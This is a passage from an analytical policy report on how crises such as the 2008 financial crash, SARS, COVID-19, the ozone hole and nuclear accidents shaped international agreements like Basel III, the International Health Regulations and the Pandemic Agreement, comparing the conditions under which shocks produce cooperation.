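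Much of the content was ready too. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, the forum had published 67 recommendations, including stricter capital rules for complex securities. Andrew Crockett, the forum's first chairman, had argued in 2000 that supervisors should watch the whole financial system as well as each bank. Selling assets in a downturn may be prudent for one bank, but if they all do it, prices collapse and every bank is worse off. At about the same time, Spain started making banks build up reserves in good years. These ideas had little influence on international rules before the crisis, but afterwards they helped produce a new "countercyclical" capital requirement that rises during credit booms.

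Basel III took one year from proposal to text, whereas Basel II took five, from June 1999 to June 2004. But Basel II changed how banks measure risk, which is technically difficult and affects each bank differently. The 2010 agreement mainly raised the amount of capital required and tightened the definition of capital. The committee turned to the measurement of risk in 2011 and finished in December 2017, so that part took about as long as Basel II. The crisis helped governments agree quickly on how much capital to require, but apparently not on the harder question of how to measure risk.

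The crisis also made it easier to agree on a capital requirement. Banks that had just needed public money could not easily argue against stricter rules, and after 2008 their creditors also wanted them to hold more capital. Governments with weaker banks still bargained over the timetable. When the committee announced the outline in July 2010, one country, widely reported to be Germany, withheld its agreement until it knew the required capital levels and the transition period.

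### What the new minimum meant for a bank

Under the old rules, a bank with 100 billion in risk-weighted assets needed at least 2 billion in common equity, the strictest kind of capital, which is essentially shareholders' money. BIS's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010) sets out a new minimum of 4.5 billion for the same bank, plus a "conservation buffer" of 2.5 billion, for a total of 7 billion.

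If the bank lost 2 billion, it would have no common equity left under the old minimum. Under the new rules it would still have 5 billion, which is above the minimum, but it would have to keep its profits until it had rebuilt some of the buffer. Regulators wanted this restriction because some banks had kept paying dividends and bonuses during the crisis even as their capital shrank, since no bank wanted to look weak by stopping first.

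The real increase was larger than the difference between the old and new figures, because the old 2 billion could include items that are worth little when a bank is in trouble. Banks must now deduct most of these items before counting their capital. In a credit boom, a regulator can also require up to 2.5 billion more.

Risk weights could also make a weak bank look sound. Shortly before it failed, Lehman reported a risk-based capital ratio of about 11 per cent, well above the international minimum. Basel III therefore added a leverage ratio, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores the weights, which the committee first tested at 3 per cent. If our bank's 100 billion in risk-weighted assets came from 300 billion in total assets that the rules treated as fairly safe, the leverage ratio would require 9 billion in capital. The risk-based minimum for the same type of capital, which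 is slightly broader than common equity, would be only 6 billion.

### Did the system work?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner was pessimistic in 2008 but later decided he had been wrong. In *The System Worked* (2014), he argues that international economic institutions responded quickly to a shock that was initially worse than the one in 1929. According to a Council on Foreign Relations summary of his case, world share prices and house prices fell further in the first ten months than at the start of the Great Depression. In the 1930s, governments made the slump worse by raising tariffs against one another. After 2008 they mostly did not, and they also agreed on new financial rules. A critical review in Boston Review accepts that the world avoided a second Great Depression, which many analysts had feared.

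Eric Helleiner, another political scientist, takes nearly the opposite view in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014). He argues that the most important international help in 2008 came from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, which lent dollars to foreign central banks. This lending peaked at almost $600 billion and did not depend on the G20. He also points out that the dollar kept its dominant role and that the Financial Stability Board had little formal power. In his view, the new financial rules adjusted governments' pre-crisis approach rather than replacing it.

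Drezner and Helleiner differ partly because Drezner compares the outcome with the 1930s, while Helleiner compares it with the transformation many people expected in 2008. Helleiner is right that the institutions hardly changed, and the reliance on existing bodies and proposals supports his view. But existing institutions can still change a rule substantially, and the increase from 2 per cent to 7 per cent made banks considerably safer. The committee probably would not have agreed to such a large increase without the crisis.

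Later events have supported Helleiner's doubts about enforcement. The committee's standards don't bind a country until its government writes them into law. Since 2012 members have reviewed one another's rules. In 2014 reviewers judged the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", largely because of special treatment for loans to small businesses and some derivatives trades, but the EU kept those exceptions.

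### Written in haste, or weakened at leisure

Drawing on the 2008 crisis, the Yale legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that financial laws almost always follow a crisis, when legislators know least about what went wrong. They feel they must act, so they adopt whatever proposals are available, and the resulting laws are hard to repeal. Romano therefore wants such laws to expire after a few years unless legislators renew them.

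The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, offers some support for Romano's criticism. One of its best-known provisions, the Volcker rule, stops banks from trading for their own profit, although few economists think such trading was a main cause of the crisis. Five agencies took more than three years to write the rule's detailed regulations. The criticism applies less well to Basel III. The Basel Committee had a year of consultation and estimates of how much capital banks would need, and it was addressing thin capital, which was a central weakness.

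John Coffee of Columbia thinks the greater danger comes later, when the public loses interest and the industry persuades regulators to delay the rules, grant exceptions or enforce them gently. He calls this the "regulatory sine curve". Banks are few and well organised and care about financial rules all the time, while voters care only after a crash, so legislators can overcome the industry's resistance only briefly. This is close to Kingdon's idea of a policy window. Coffee thinks an expiry date for the rules would make matters worse, because the vote on renewal would come just when the industry had regained its influence.

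Romano's theory implies that bad rules will last too long, while Coffee's implies that good rules will not last long enough. When regulators loosen a rule, that alone does not show which theory is right, because they may have learned that the rule was unnecessary or forgotten why they wrote it. Supporters of deregulation prefer the first explanation. In March 2026, the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, supported proposals that would reduce American requirements. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell*, Powell (2026) observed that "it has been almost two decades since the crisis" and that regulators had come to see that parts of the framework might need adjusting.

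### What has weakened so far

Regulators set a ten-year timetable to avoid forcing banks to cut lending during a weak recovery. Banks had to meet a 3.5 per cent minimum in 2013 and 4.5 per cent in 2015, and then build up the buffer between 2016 and 2019. The timetable did less harm than one might expect from what looks like an early concession to banks. Most large banks reached the final ratios years early, because investors did not want to hold shares in the ones that lagged behind. The committee retreated more clearly in January 2013, when it widened the range of assets that banks could count towards a new requirement to keep easily sold assets for emergencies, and delayed the requirement's full application from 2015 to 2019.

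By the time the committee turned to risk measurement, its members were less willing to impose new requirements. Large banks could use their own models to calculate risk weights, and the results varied so much that investors had lost faith in them. If a bank has 100 billion in risk-weighted assets under the standard method and its own model cuts that to 60 billion, its capital requirement falls from 7 billion to 4.2 billion. In 2016 the heads of central banks and regulators told the committee to reduce the variation without significantly raising requirements overall. European governments, whose banks relied heavily on models, resisted a strict limit. The compromise, reached in December 2017, was an "output floor" of 72.5 per cent of the standard figure. The bank in this example would have to count at least 72.5 billion, whatever its model showed, and hold about 5.1 billion in capital.

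Countries were to start applying the 2017 revisions in 2022, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the committee gave them another year. In the United States, Congress had loosened regulation in 2018 by exempting many banks with less than $250 billion in assets from the strictest rules. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $210 billion, failed in March 2023 after depositors, alarmed by its losses on bonds, withdrew $42 billion in a day. The looser rules had allowed the bank to leave those losses out when calculating its capital. In its own review, the Fed blamed the bank's managers first, but also lighter regulation and weak supervision.

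This new, much smaller shock brought a proposal for stricter rules. In July 2023 American regulators published a plan to implement the 2017 revisions. It would have raised the largest banks' requirements by 19 per cent, according to Banking Dive. Banks campaigned hard against it, even advertising during televised football games. In 2024 Michael Barr, the Fed official in charge of supervision, proposed a compromise increase of 9 per cent, but regulators never adopted it. Barr gave up that post in early 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, but remained on the Fed's board.

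His successor, Michelle Bowman, led work on the plan regulators published in March 2026. It would cut capital requirements by 4.8 per cent for the largest banks and by 7.8 per cent for the smallest group, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The cut comes from a smaller surcharge on the biggest banks and from changes to the Fed's stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a severe recession. The Basel part of the plan would raise requirements by 1.4 per cent on average for some banks, according to Mondaq.

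Bowman argues that some post-crisis rules discouraged lending and pushed business to less regulated firms outside the banking system without making banks much safer. Those firms have grown since 2008, though years of low interest rates also encouraged investors to put money into them. The US surcharge is also stricter than the international standard requires, so part of the cut would only bring American rules closer to those elsewhere.

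Barr cast the only vote against the plan at the Fed. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, counts more than 20 significant ways it falls short of Basel III. For trading risks, the plan drops the output floor and uses the standard formula as an upper limit on the requirement instead of a lower one. Barr calculates that the plan, together with a looser leverage ratio that the Fed adopted in November 2025, would lower the biggest banks' requirements for the slightly broader type of capital by $60 billion, or 6 per cent.

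The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes the overall reduction in large banks' capital requirements as modest, while Kress, a professor at the University of Michigan, and two co-authors think the plan would weaken the rules substantially. The change is small compared with the pre-2008 rules. If a large American bank must now hold $11 billion in capital against $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, a 4.8 per cent cut removes about half a billion dollars. The 4.5 per cent minimum and the basic buffer have remained in place for sixteen years. Coffee's theory fits the direction of American policy since 2018, but the industry has so far regained only a fraction of what it gave up.

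Banks have asked for more. In June 2026 they planned to press for lower capital requirements on trading and none on unused credit card limits, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026). The Fed approved the stress-test changes six to one on 30 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The tests will now average results over two years, and the Fed will invite comments on its scenarios in advance. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to adopt the capital rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

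Barr fears that a weak American version would start a "race to the bottom" among regulators. The long American delay has already affected other countries. In January 2025 British regulators postponed their version of the 2017 revisions to January 2027, saying they wanted to know what the United States would do. The EU applied most of the revisions in 2025 but put off the rules on trading until 2027, so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage against American ones.

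## SARS, COVID-19 and the rules for epidemics

A country that promptly reports a disease outbreak can lose trade and tourists, much as a country that tightens its bank rules alone can lose business. Two epidemics pushed governments to work on this problem through the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, and by May 2005 WHO's members had adopted much stronger rules on reporting outbreaks. COVID-19 killed many millions, but the treaty that governments negotiated in response was still not open for signature by early December 2026, almost seven years after the disease appeared.

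### Ten years to revise the rules

The main international law on epidemics is the International Health Regulations. Before 2005 they required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so countries had no duty to report HIV cases. Governments often kept quiet even about the three listed diseases, because other countries tended to overreact. WHO's *Global Crises* (2002) estimates that India lost $1.7 billion after a 1994 plague outbreak. WHO could do little when a government kept quiet, since the regulations relied entirely on that government's reports.

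In 1995, WHO's members asked it to revise its rules for epidemics. An early plan to have countries report groups of symptoms instead of named diseases did not work in trials. By May 2002, six months before the first known cases of SARS, WHO was circulating new proposals.

| | Old regulations | WHO's proposals, May 2002 | Regulations of 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to report | Cholera, plague and yellow fever | Any "public health emergency of international concern" | Any event that may be such an emergency, whatever its cause |
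| How to decide | Check the list | Consider how serious and unexpected the event is, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions | Ask the same four questions, and report within 24 hours if at least two answers are yes |
| Unofficial sources | No role | WHO may use them, and countries must answer its questions | The same, with 24 hours for a first reply |
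| If a government stays silent | WHO has no remedy | WHO may warn other countries and recommend measures | WHO may also declare an international emergency without the government's consent |

SARS began in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. Chinese officials treated the outbreak as a secret and told WHO about it only on 11 February 2003, after rumours had spread. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, where other guests caught the virus and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that hospitals in Beijing had many more SARS patients than the government admitted. China's leaders then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing.

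The main ideas in the new rules were already in the 2002 proposals, but China's concealment of SARS made the proposals much harder to argue against. The concealment did not break the old regulations, which applied only to listed diseases and so did not cover a new one. In May 2003, during the outbreak, WHO's members told the organisation to start using unofficial reports at once, two years before the revised regulations made this permanent. WHO had also issued global alerts and advised against travel to affected places, so governments had seen it use the powers it was asking for.

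*Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes governments as "pushed into action" by SARS. David Heymann, who led WHO's response to the outbreak, recalled at the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* that work on revising the International Health Regulations intensified in 2004. Fears raised by the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001, and by a deadly bird flu that was spreading in Asia by early 2004, also contributed. SARS probably did more than either, but it sped up a revision that was already under way.

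The regulations took effect in June 2007. They needed no ratification, because WHO's constitution lets its assembly adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not object in time. The regulations required countries to build the ability to detect outbreaks but provided no money for this. By 2014, only 64 of 196 countries said they had done so.

### The rules meet COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 WHO staff learned of an unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan from a local health notice and a website that tracks disease reports. They asked China about it the next day and received a late reply on 3 January. The new rule on unofficial sources had worked, but WHO could not make China share what it knew or let investigators in. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

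WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its expert committee split over whether to do so. Most governments then did little until March. The regulations allowed WHO to declare an emergency but gave it no power to make governments respond.

WHO estimates that 13.3 to 16.6 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. Some estimates that include later years exceed 25 million. In December 2021, WHO's members agreed to negotiate a new treaty and set a deadline of May 2024.

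Countries missed the deadline, but on 1 June 2024 they agreed on amendments to the 2005 regulations. These created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find money. A new committee oversees how countries carry out the regulations, but it cannot punish them. The NUS Centre for International Law (2024) expects the amendments to strengthen countries' defences gradually if governments commit the staff and money. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States had rejected them in July.

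WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and eleven abstained. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it will bind only countries that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. It covers prevention, research, and the supply of vaccines and drugs. It states that WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans.

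### The unfinished annex

Governments put off the hardest question by leaving it to an annex, and no country can sign the agreement until they have adopted that annex. Under the annex, countries where a dangerous pathogen appears would quickly share samples of it and its genetic sequence, which companies need to make tests and vaccines. In return, participating companies would set aside 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic for WHO to distribute, at least half of it free.

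WHO's members had a partial model in a similar exchange for influenza, created in 2011 with contracts between WHO and manufacturers. It came about because Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. Extending the exchange to other pathogens has been difficult, partly because a company may now need only a genetic sequence from an open database rather than a physical sample.

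*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing plans. The African countries want each country to keep control of its samples and raw data, and want users to accept binding duties early. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases, with more flexible conditions. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable duties from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that this could slow research, burden small companies and lead users to bypass the system.

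Both sides have a point. Scientists shared the coronavirus's sequence openly in January 2020, and companies began designing vaccines within days. But rich countries received those vaccines first, so poor countries have little reason to give up their main source of leverage in exchange for a promise.

In May 2026 governments gave themselves another year to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). At the September talks, nearly every regional group that spoke raised the question of contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Some delegations saw no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*), but one of the agreement's architects disagreed that month (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against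 Losing Momentum*). After another round in November, governments repeated that they aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

The agreement therefore has no ratifications. The United States is not taking part. President Trump ordered it out of the talks on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the country left WHO a year later.

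### Why the larger shock achieved less

The responses to SARS and COVID-19 suggest that the size of a shock does not determine how much governments cooperate. COVID-19 caused nearly 20,000 times as many deaths in two years as SARS did, but the response to it was slower to start and, so far, has been weaker. Governments adopted the 2005 regulations two years after the SARS outbreak, while the Pandemic Agreement took more than five years from the declaration of an emergency and is still incomplete.

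The comparison is not quite fair to the later negotiators, who wrote a treaty from scratch in three and a half years. The revision of the regulations took ten years in all, and SARS came seven years in, when a set of proposals was ready.

The later negotiators also had a harder task, because one country's gain was more often another's loss. The 2005 regulations mainly required governments to share information, which costs little except during an outbreak. Once countries had accepted that duty, the remaining disputes were about who gets scarce vaccines, who pays for laboratories in poor countries, and whether companies must share their technology.

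The pandemic made these disputes worse. In April 2020 WHO and its partners launched COVAX, a scheme through which countries would buy vaccines together and share them fairly, with the aim of delivering 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. But rich countries signed their own contracts with manufacturers, some for several times as many doses as they had people, and COVAX had to wait behind them. In spring 2021 India, which was making most of COVAX's early supply, stopped exports to deal with its own epidemic. COVAX delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022. By then about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with roughly three-quarters in rich ones.

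Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccinating 40 per cent of every country's population by the end of 2021 would have prevented about 600,000 more COVID-19 deaths in the first year of vaccination. Governments had contained SARS before a vaccine existed, so it caused no similar resentment over hoarding.

The cause of COVID-19 was also in dispute. In June 2025 WHO's expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the data the group had requested. Many governments wanted a thorough investigation, but after Australia called for one in April 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley and wine. The cause of an AI-assisted pandemic, which some people imagine as a warning about AI, could be disputed in the same way.

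The pandemic came when relations between the United States and China were already poor. Trump blamed WHO for trusting China and first tried to withdraw the United States from it in 2020. In the UN Security Council, the two countries argued for more than three months over whether a resolution calling for ceasefires during the pandemic should mention WHO. By comparison, the Council passed a sweeping, binding resolution on terrorism seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

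Finally, people were tired of pandemic measures. DeLeo and colleagues cite the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that concern about a problem fades as people realise what the remedies would require. With COVID-19, people had already lived through the remedies, and by the time detailed negotiations began, many voters associated pandemic policy with closed schools and lost work. Opponents of the treaty also claimed, wrongly, that it would let WHO impose lockdowns.

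Two epidemics are too few to show that a larger shock makes agreement less likely, but a shock that hits everyone can make governments compete for the same supplies and leave them with grievances against one another. SARS frightened governments enough to get their attention, and it was so brief that they could still give some of that attention to reaching an agreement.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

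In gain-of-function research, scientists alter viruses and bacteria in ways that may make them more infectious or deadly, to learn how they might evolve or to help design vaccines. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that COVID-19 should have led to a ban on the riskiest experiments. In their view, even a remote chance that such work had killed millions should have been enough, because few researchers do it and its benefits so far have been negligible. They don't claim that it caused the pandemic. They wrote that, as of August 2025, the research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world.

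From 2014 to 2017, before COVID-19, the United States paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and a related virus. It then replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the pandemic, and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, led to broader review rules in May 2024. These rules were still narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists.

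In May 2025 Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review projects that might qualify. Violators can lose federal research money for up to five years.

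This is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted than anything that existed when they wrote. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition. But the policy came more than six years after the pandemic began, and it mainly controls how one government spends its money. Laboratories that receive no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, stopping all such research by American institutions would require a new law. The policy also leaves computer-based design of new pathogens largely unrestricted.

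Deciding which experiments to ban has also been harder than the case for a ban suggests. Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of the next pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* he warns that officials could apply the new wording in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

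No treaty bans these experiments. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing pathogens as weapons, but it allows research for peaceful purposes and has no inspectors. The Pandemic Agreement calls on countries to manage the risks of laboratory work but does not prohibit any of it. The American policy encourages other countries to stop dangerous gain-of-function research, but the United States has left the World Health Organization, where governments would be most likely to discuss it.

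American controls on synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a virus, have a similar gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new screening rules apply only to federally funded science. Congress could extend them to other buyers, and a draft law to do so already exists.

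## What separates the shocks that led to agreements

The damage a shock does is a poor guide to what governments will agree to afterwards, so the table compares the cases on other features. It lists the quickest agreements first. It includes the ozone hole because scientists reported it in 1985, before ozone loss had done any known large-scale harm.

| Shock and result | Time to agreement | In place beforehand | Harm across borders | Was the cause clear? | Cost to those who had to agree | Left out | Did it hold? |
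| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 September: Resolution 1373 | 17 days | Financing convention with four parties | Deaths in one country, wider threat | Yes | Low | Definition of terrorism, expiry date | Yes, often too broadly |
| Chernobyl: two conventions | 5 months | Detailed voluntary guidelines | Yes | Yes | Low without an accident | Weapons, safety standards | Partly |
| Missile crisis: hotline | 8 months | A phrase or two in draft treaties | Threatened | Yes | Trivial | Arms limits, observers | Yes |
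| SARS: health regulations | About 2 years | WHO's 2002 proposals | Yes | Yes, after concealment | Low between outbreaks | Money, enforcement | Partly |
| 2008 crisis: Basel III | 27 months | Older rules, some proposals | Yes | Several causes | High for banks | Measurement of risk, until 2017 | Mostly |
| Ozone hole: Montreal Protocol | 28 months | Convention without controls | Expected | Not until 1988 | High but uncertain | Full phase-out, at first | Yes, and governments tightened it |
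| Fukushima: Vienna Declaration | Almost 4 years, not binding | Binding safety convention | Little | Yes | Up to billions of dollars | Duty to upgrade old plants | Mixed |
| COVID-19: Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years, unfinished | 2005 regulations, influenza scheme | Yes | Disputed | High | Annex on samples and vaccines | Not in force |
| Bhopal: labour convention | Over 8 years | Stalled UN code | No | Disputed | High for companies | Parent companies' liability | Few ratifications |
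| Three Mile Island | No treaty | National regulators | No | Yes | Modest, mostly domestic | Not applicable | Industry inspections continue |

Cost fits the results better than any other column in the table. The three quickest agreements required little of the governments that had to approve them, partly because negotiators had left out the expensive or divisive parts.

Basel III and the Montreal Protocol are the exceptions, because both imposed real costs yet took little more than two years. But both made it harder for a country that stayed out to undercut those that complied. Basel III set one minimum standard for all the main banking centres, and parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. The Swiss amendment on old reactors had no similar provision, and a country that refused to ratify it would have kept its cheaper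 reactors.

### Five proposed conditions

The essay that attributed the lack of a treaty after Three Mile Island to the lack of harm abroad also proposes five conditions that make a warning shot more likely to produce an international agreement: capable institutions, a clear cause, harm across borders, political alignment and available solutions. The essay relies mainly on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, so the other cases in this report are a partly independent check on these conditions.

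Existing institutions save time. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and it might have stayed away from a conference called by Western governments. But the IAEA was also available after Fukushima, and the WHO after COVID-19 emerged, so an existing institution is not enough by itself.

Bhopal lacked both a clear cause and harm abroad, which helps explain why it produced so little. Its cause was disputed, and all the victims were in India. Fukushima fits this explanation less well, because its cause was clear but its results were still weak. The 11 September attacks also fit badly, because nearly all the deaths were in one country, yet the Security Council legislated for every country within three weeks. A threat to other countries does not clearly separate the attacks from Fukushima, since al-Qaeda threatened many countries but a reactor of an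 old design also threatens its neighbours.

Political alignment is the hardest condition to test, because it comes close to restating the result. If it means good relations between governments, the cases contradict it. Cold War enemies agreed to the hotline and the Chernobyl conventions, and in 2014 the United States and Russia both opposed the Swiss amendment while they were quarrelling over Ukraine. If it means that the governments concerned all want the particular measure, it is true of every agreement and can't be used to predict one without an explanation of why they want it.

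Having a solution ready does not clearly explain which shocks led to agreements either. Switzerland had a finished two-sentence text, but it failed because the governments with the most old reactors did not want it. The hotline negotiators reached an agreement with almost no text ready.

Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only ten cases, so almost any list of sensible conditions can be made to fit. The essay presents its list as a rough guide, and it works best as a list of obstacles to look for. Based on the table, I would also ask what the governments that could block a measure would give up by accepting it, and whether they would lose out to those that refused.

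### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, a loss nobody had predicted. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

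Accounts differ on whether the discovery of the ozone hole led to the treaty. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes governments as "spurred on" by the discovery. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that the treaty was "not a response to harmful developments or events" but preventive action against dangers that were still theoretical.

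The dates mostly support Benedick. The Vienna conference had called for a protocol on controls, if possible by 1987, before news of the ozone hole came out. When governments adopted that protocol, scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the hole. Benedick dates the proof to March 1988 and reports that governments then moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

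The ozone hole may still have influenced the 1987 agreement by making politicians and the public less willing to wait, and a negotiator has some reason to credit diplomacy instead. But there is much stronger evidence that the hole led countries to tighten the agreement later. A clear cause seems to have been unnecessary for reaching the agreement but very useful for tightening it.

Sources also disagree about whether industry already had substitutes for CFCs. Dialogue Earth argues that research since the 1970s had made agreement easier, and that the chemical company Du Pont backed regulation because it saw a large market for alternatives. Its evidence includes a remark by a Du Pont executive, but that dates from 1988, after the treaty. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, calls the claim that a substitute was in hand "simply wrong". In comments discussed in *lost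 in ozone again* (2011), he argues that the crucial technical advances came after governments had decided to cut CFCs by half.

In both accounts, the prospect of regulation encouraged companies to look for alternatives. If Parson is right about the timing, governments could act in 1987 without a finished solution, as long as they were confident enough that companies would find one.

### The shocks that nobody counts

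People who remember mainly the famous successes can badly overestimate how often shocks lead to agreements. Suppose five shocks in a hundred do. Someone who remembers all five successes but only five of the failures will think the rate is one in two, when it is one in twenty.

Some shocks are missing from the record because governments hid them. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. The Soviet government kept the incident secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

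The false alarm could have ended as badly as the missile crisis, but it was not a focusing event because it put no pressure on either government to agree on anything. Nobody knows how many similar incidents remain secret, so nobody can calculate how often near misses lead to cooperation.

Publicity is not enough to produce an agreement either. In November 1979, American warning computers falsely showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Newspapers soon reported the error. The United States changed its own procedures, but no new treaty followed.

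### Counting events instead of agreements

A researcher can avoid part of this problem by starting with a list of events and checking what followed each one. Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, did this for the European Council, the regular summit of EU leaders. She listed 4,725 disasters, armed conflicts and terrorist attacks outside the EU between 1975 and 2012, including a disaster only if it killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000.

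Only 97 of these events, or 2 per cent, appeared in the leaders' official conclusions. The share was 7.2 per cent for conflicts and terrorist attacks but 0.5 per cent for disasters. Judging by her figures, about 11 per cent of events in neighbouring countries reached the agenda, compared with a little over 1 per cent of events elsewhere.

More deaths made an event more likely to reach the agenda, but not reliably. The Haiti earthquake of January 2010 killed more than 200,000 people, yet the EU leaders' next summit dealt only with Greek debt. Once an event was on the agenda, the number of deaths had no clear effect on how much of the text covered it, while proximity to the EU and trade with it did. The data leave out oil spills and the 2008 financial crisis, and they measure attention rather than whether an agreement followed.

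A disaster can raise attention to a problem while slowing policy on it. *Defocusing disasters* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models a government that must divide its money between rebuilding after a disaster and cutting emissions. The disaster makes voters more worried about climate change, which favours cutting emissions, but it also destroys wealth, which makes those cuts harder to afford. In the model, a moderate disaster can speed up climate policy, while a sufficiently severe one can delay it for a decade.

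Galanis and colleagues use the storms that struck western Europe in 1990 as an illustration. Concern about global warming rose most in the countries with the greatest damage relative to their economies, but the number of new climate laws rose least there. In Luxembourg, damage came to 3 per cent of GDP and the share of people seriously concerned rose by 30 per cent, yet it was the only country in the sample that did not pass climate laws more often in the following two decades. Galanis and colleagues say this is not a definitive test, which is fair because the sample is small and counting laws gives minor and major ones equal weight.

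The broadest study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), examined 85 countries that had scored their own progress in preparing for natural hazards. Under a UN framework, they scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. The researchers used a database of 10,976 events since 1970 to check whether each country's disasters in 2007–2011 had been unusually frequent or severe by its own standards. They then compared each country's scores for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015.

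Most countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters reported no more than the others and, if anything, slightly less. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their 30-year averages, with Japan's including losses from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, while Japan's did not change.

Governments may grade themselves generously, and national preparations are different from treaties. An average across many floods and storms could also hide the effect of a few exceptional events. The study is therefore good evidence that disasters don't usually bring reform, but weak evidence about whether an exceptional one can.

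### When a known danger line makes people cooperate

Laboratory experiments can rerun a simulated disaster with one thing changed, which none of these studies can do with a real one. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they all risked losing that money.

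When the risk of losing was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. One group did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. This makes sense, because a student who paid a fair share would keep €20, while one who paid nothing at a 10 per cent risk would keep €36 on average. A shock that convinces people disaster is likely can therefore make cooperation worthwhile, though half the groups failed even at 90 per cent.

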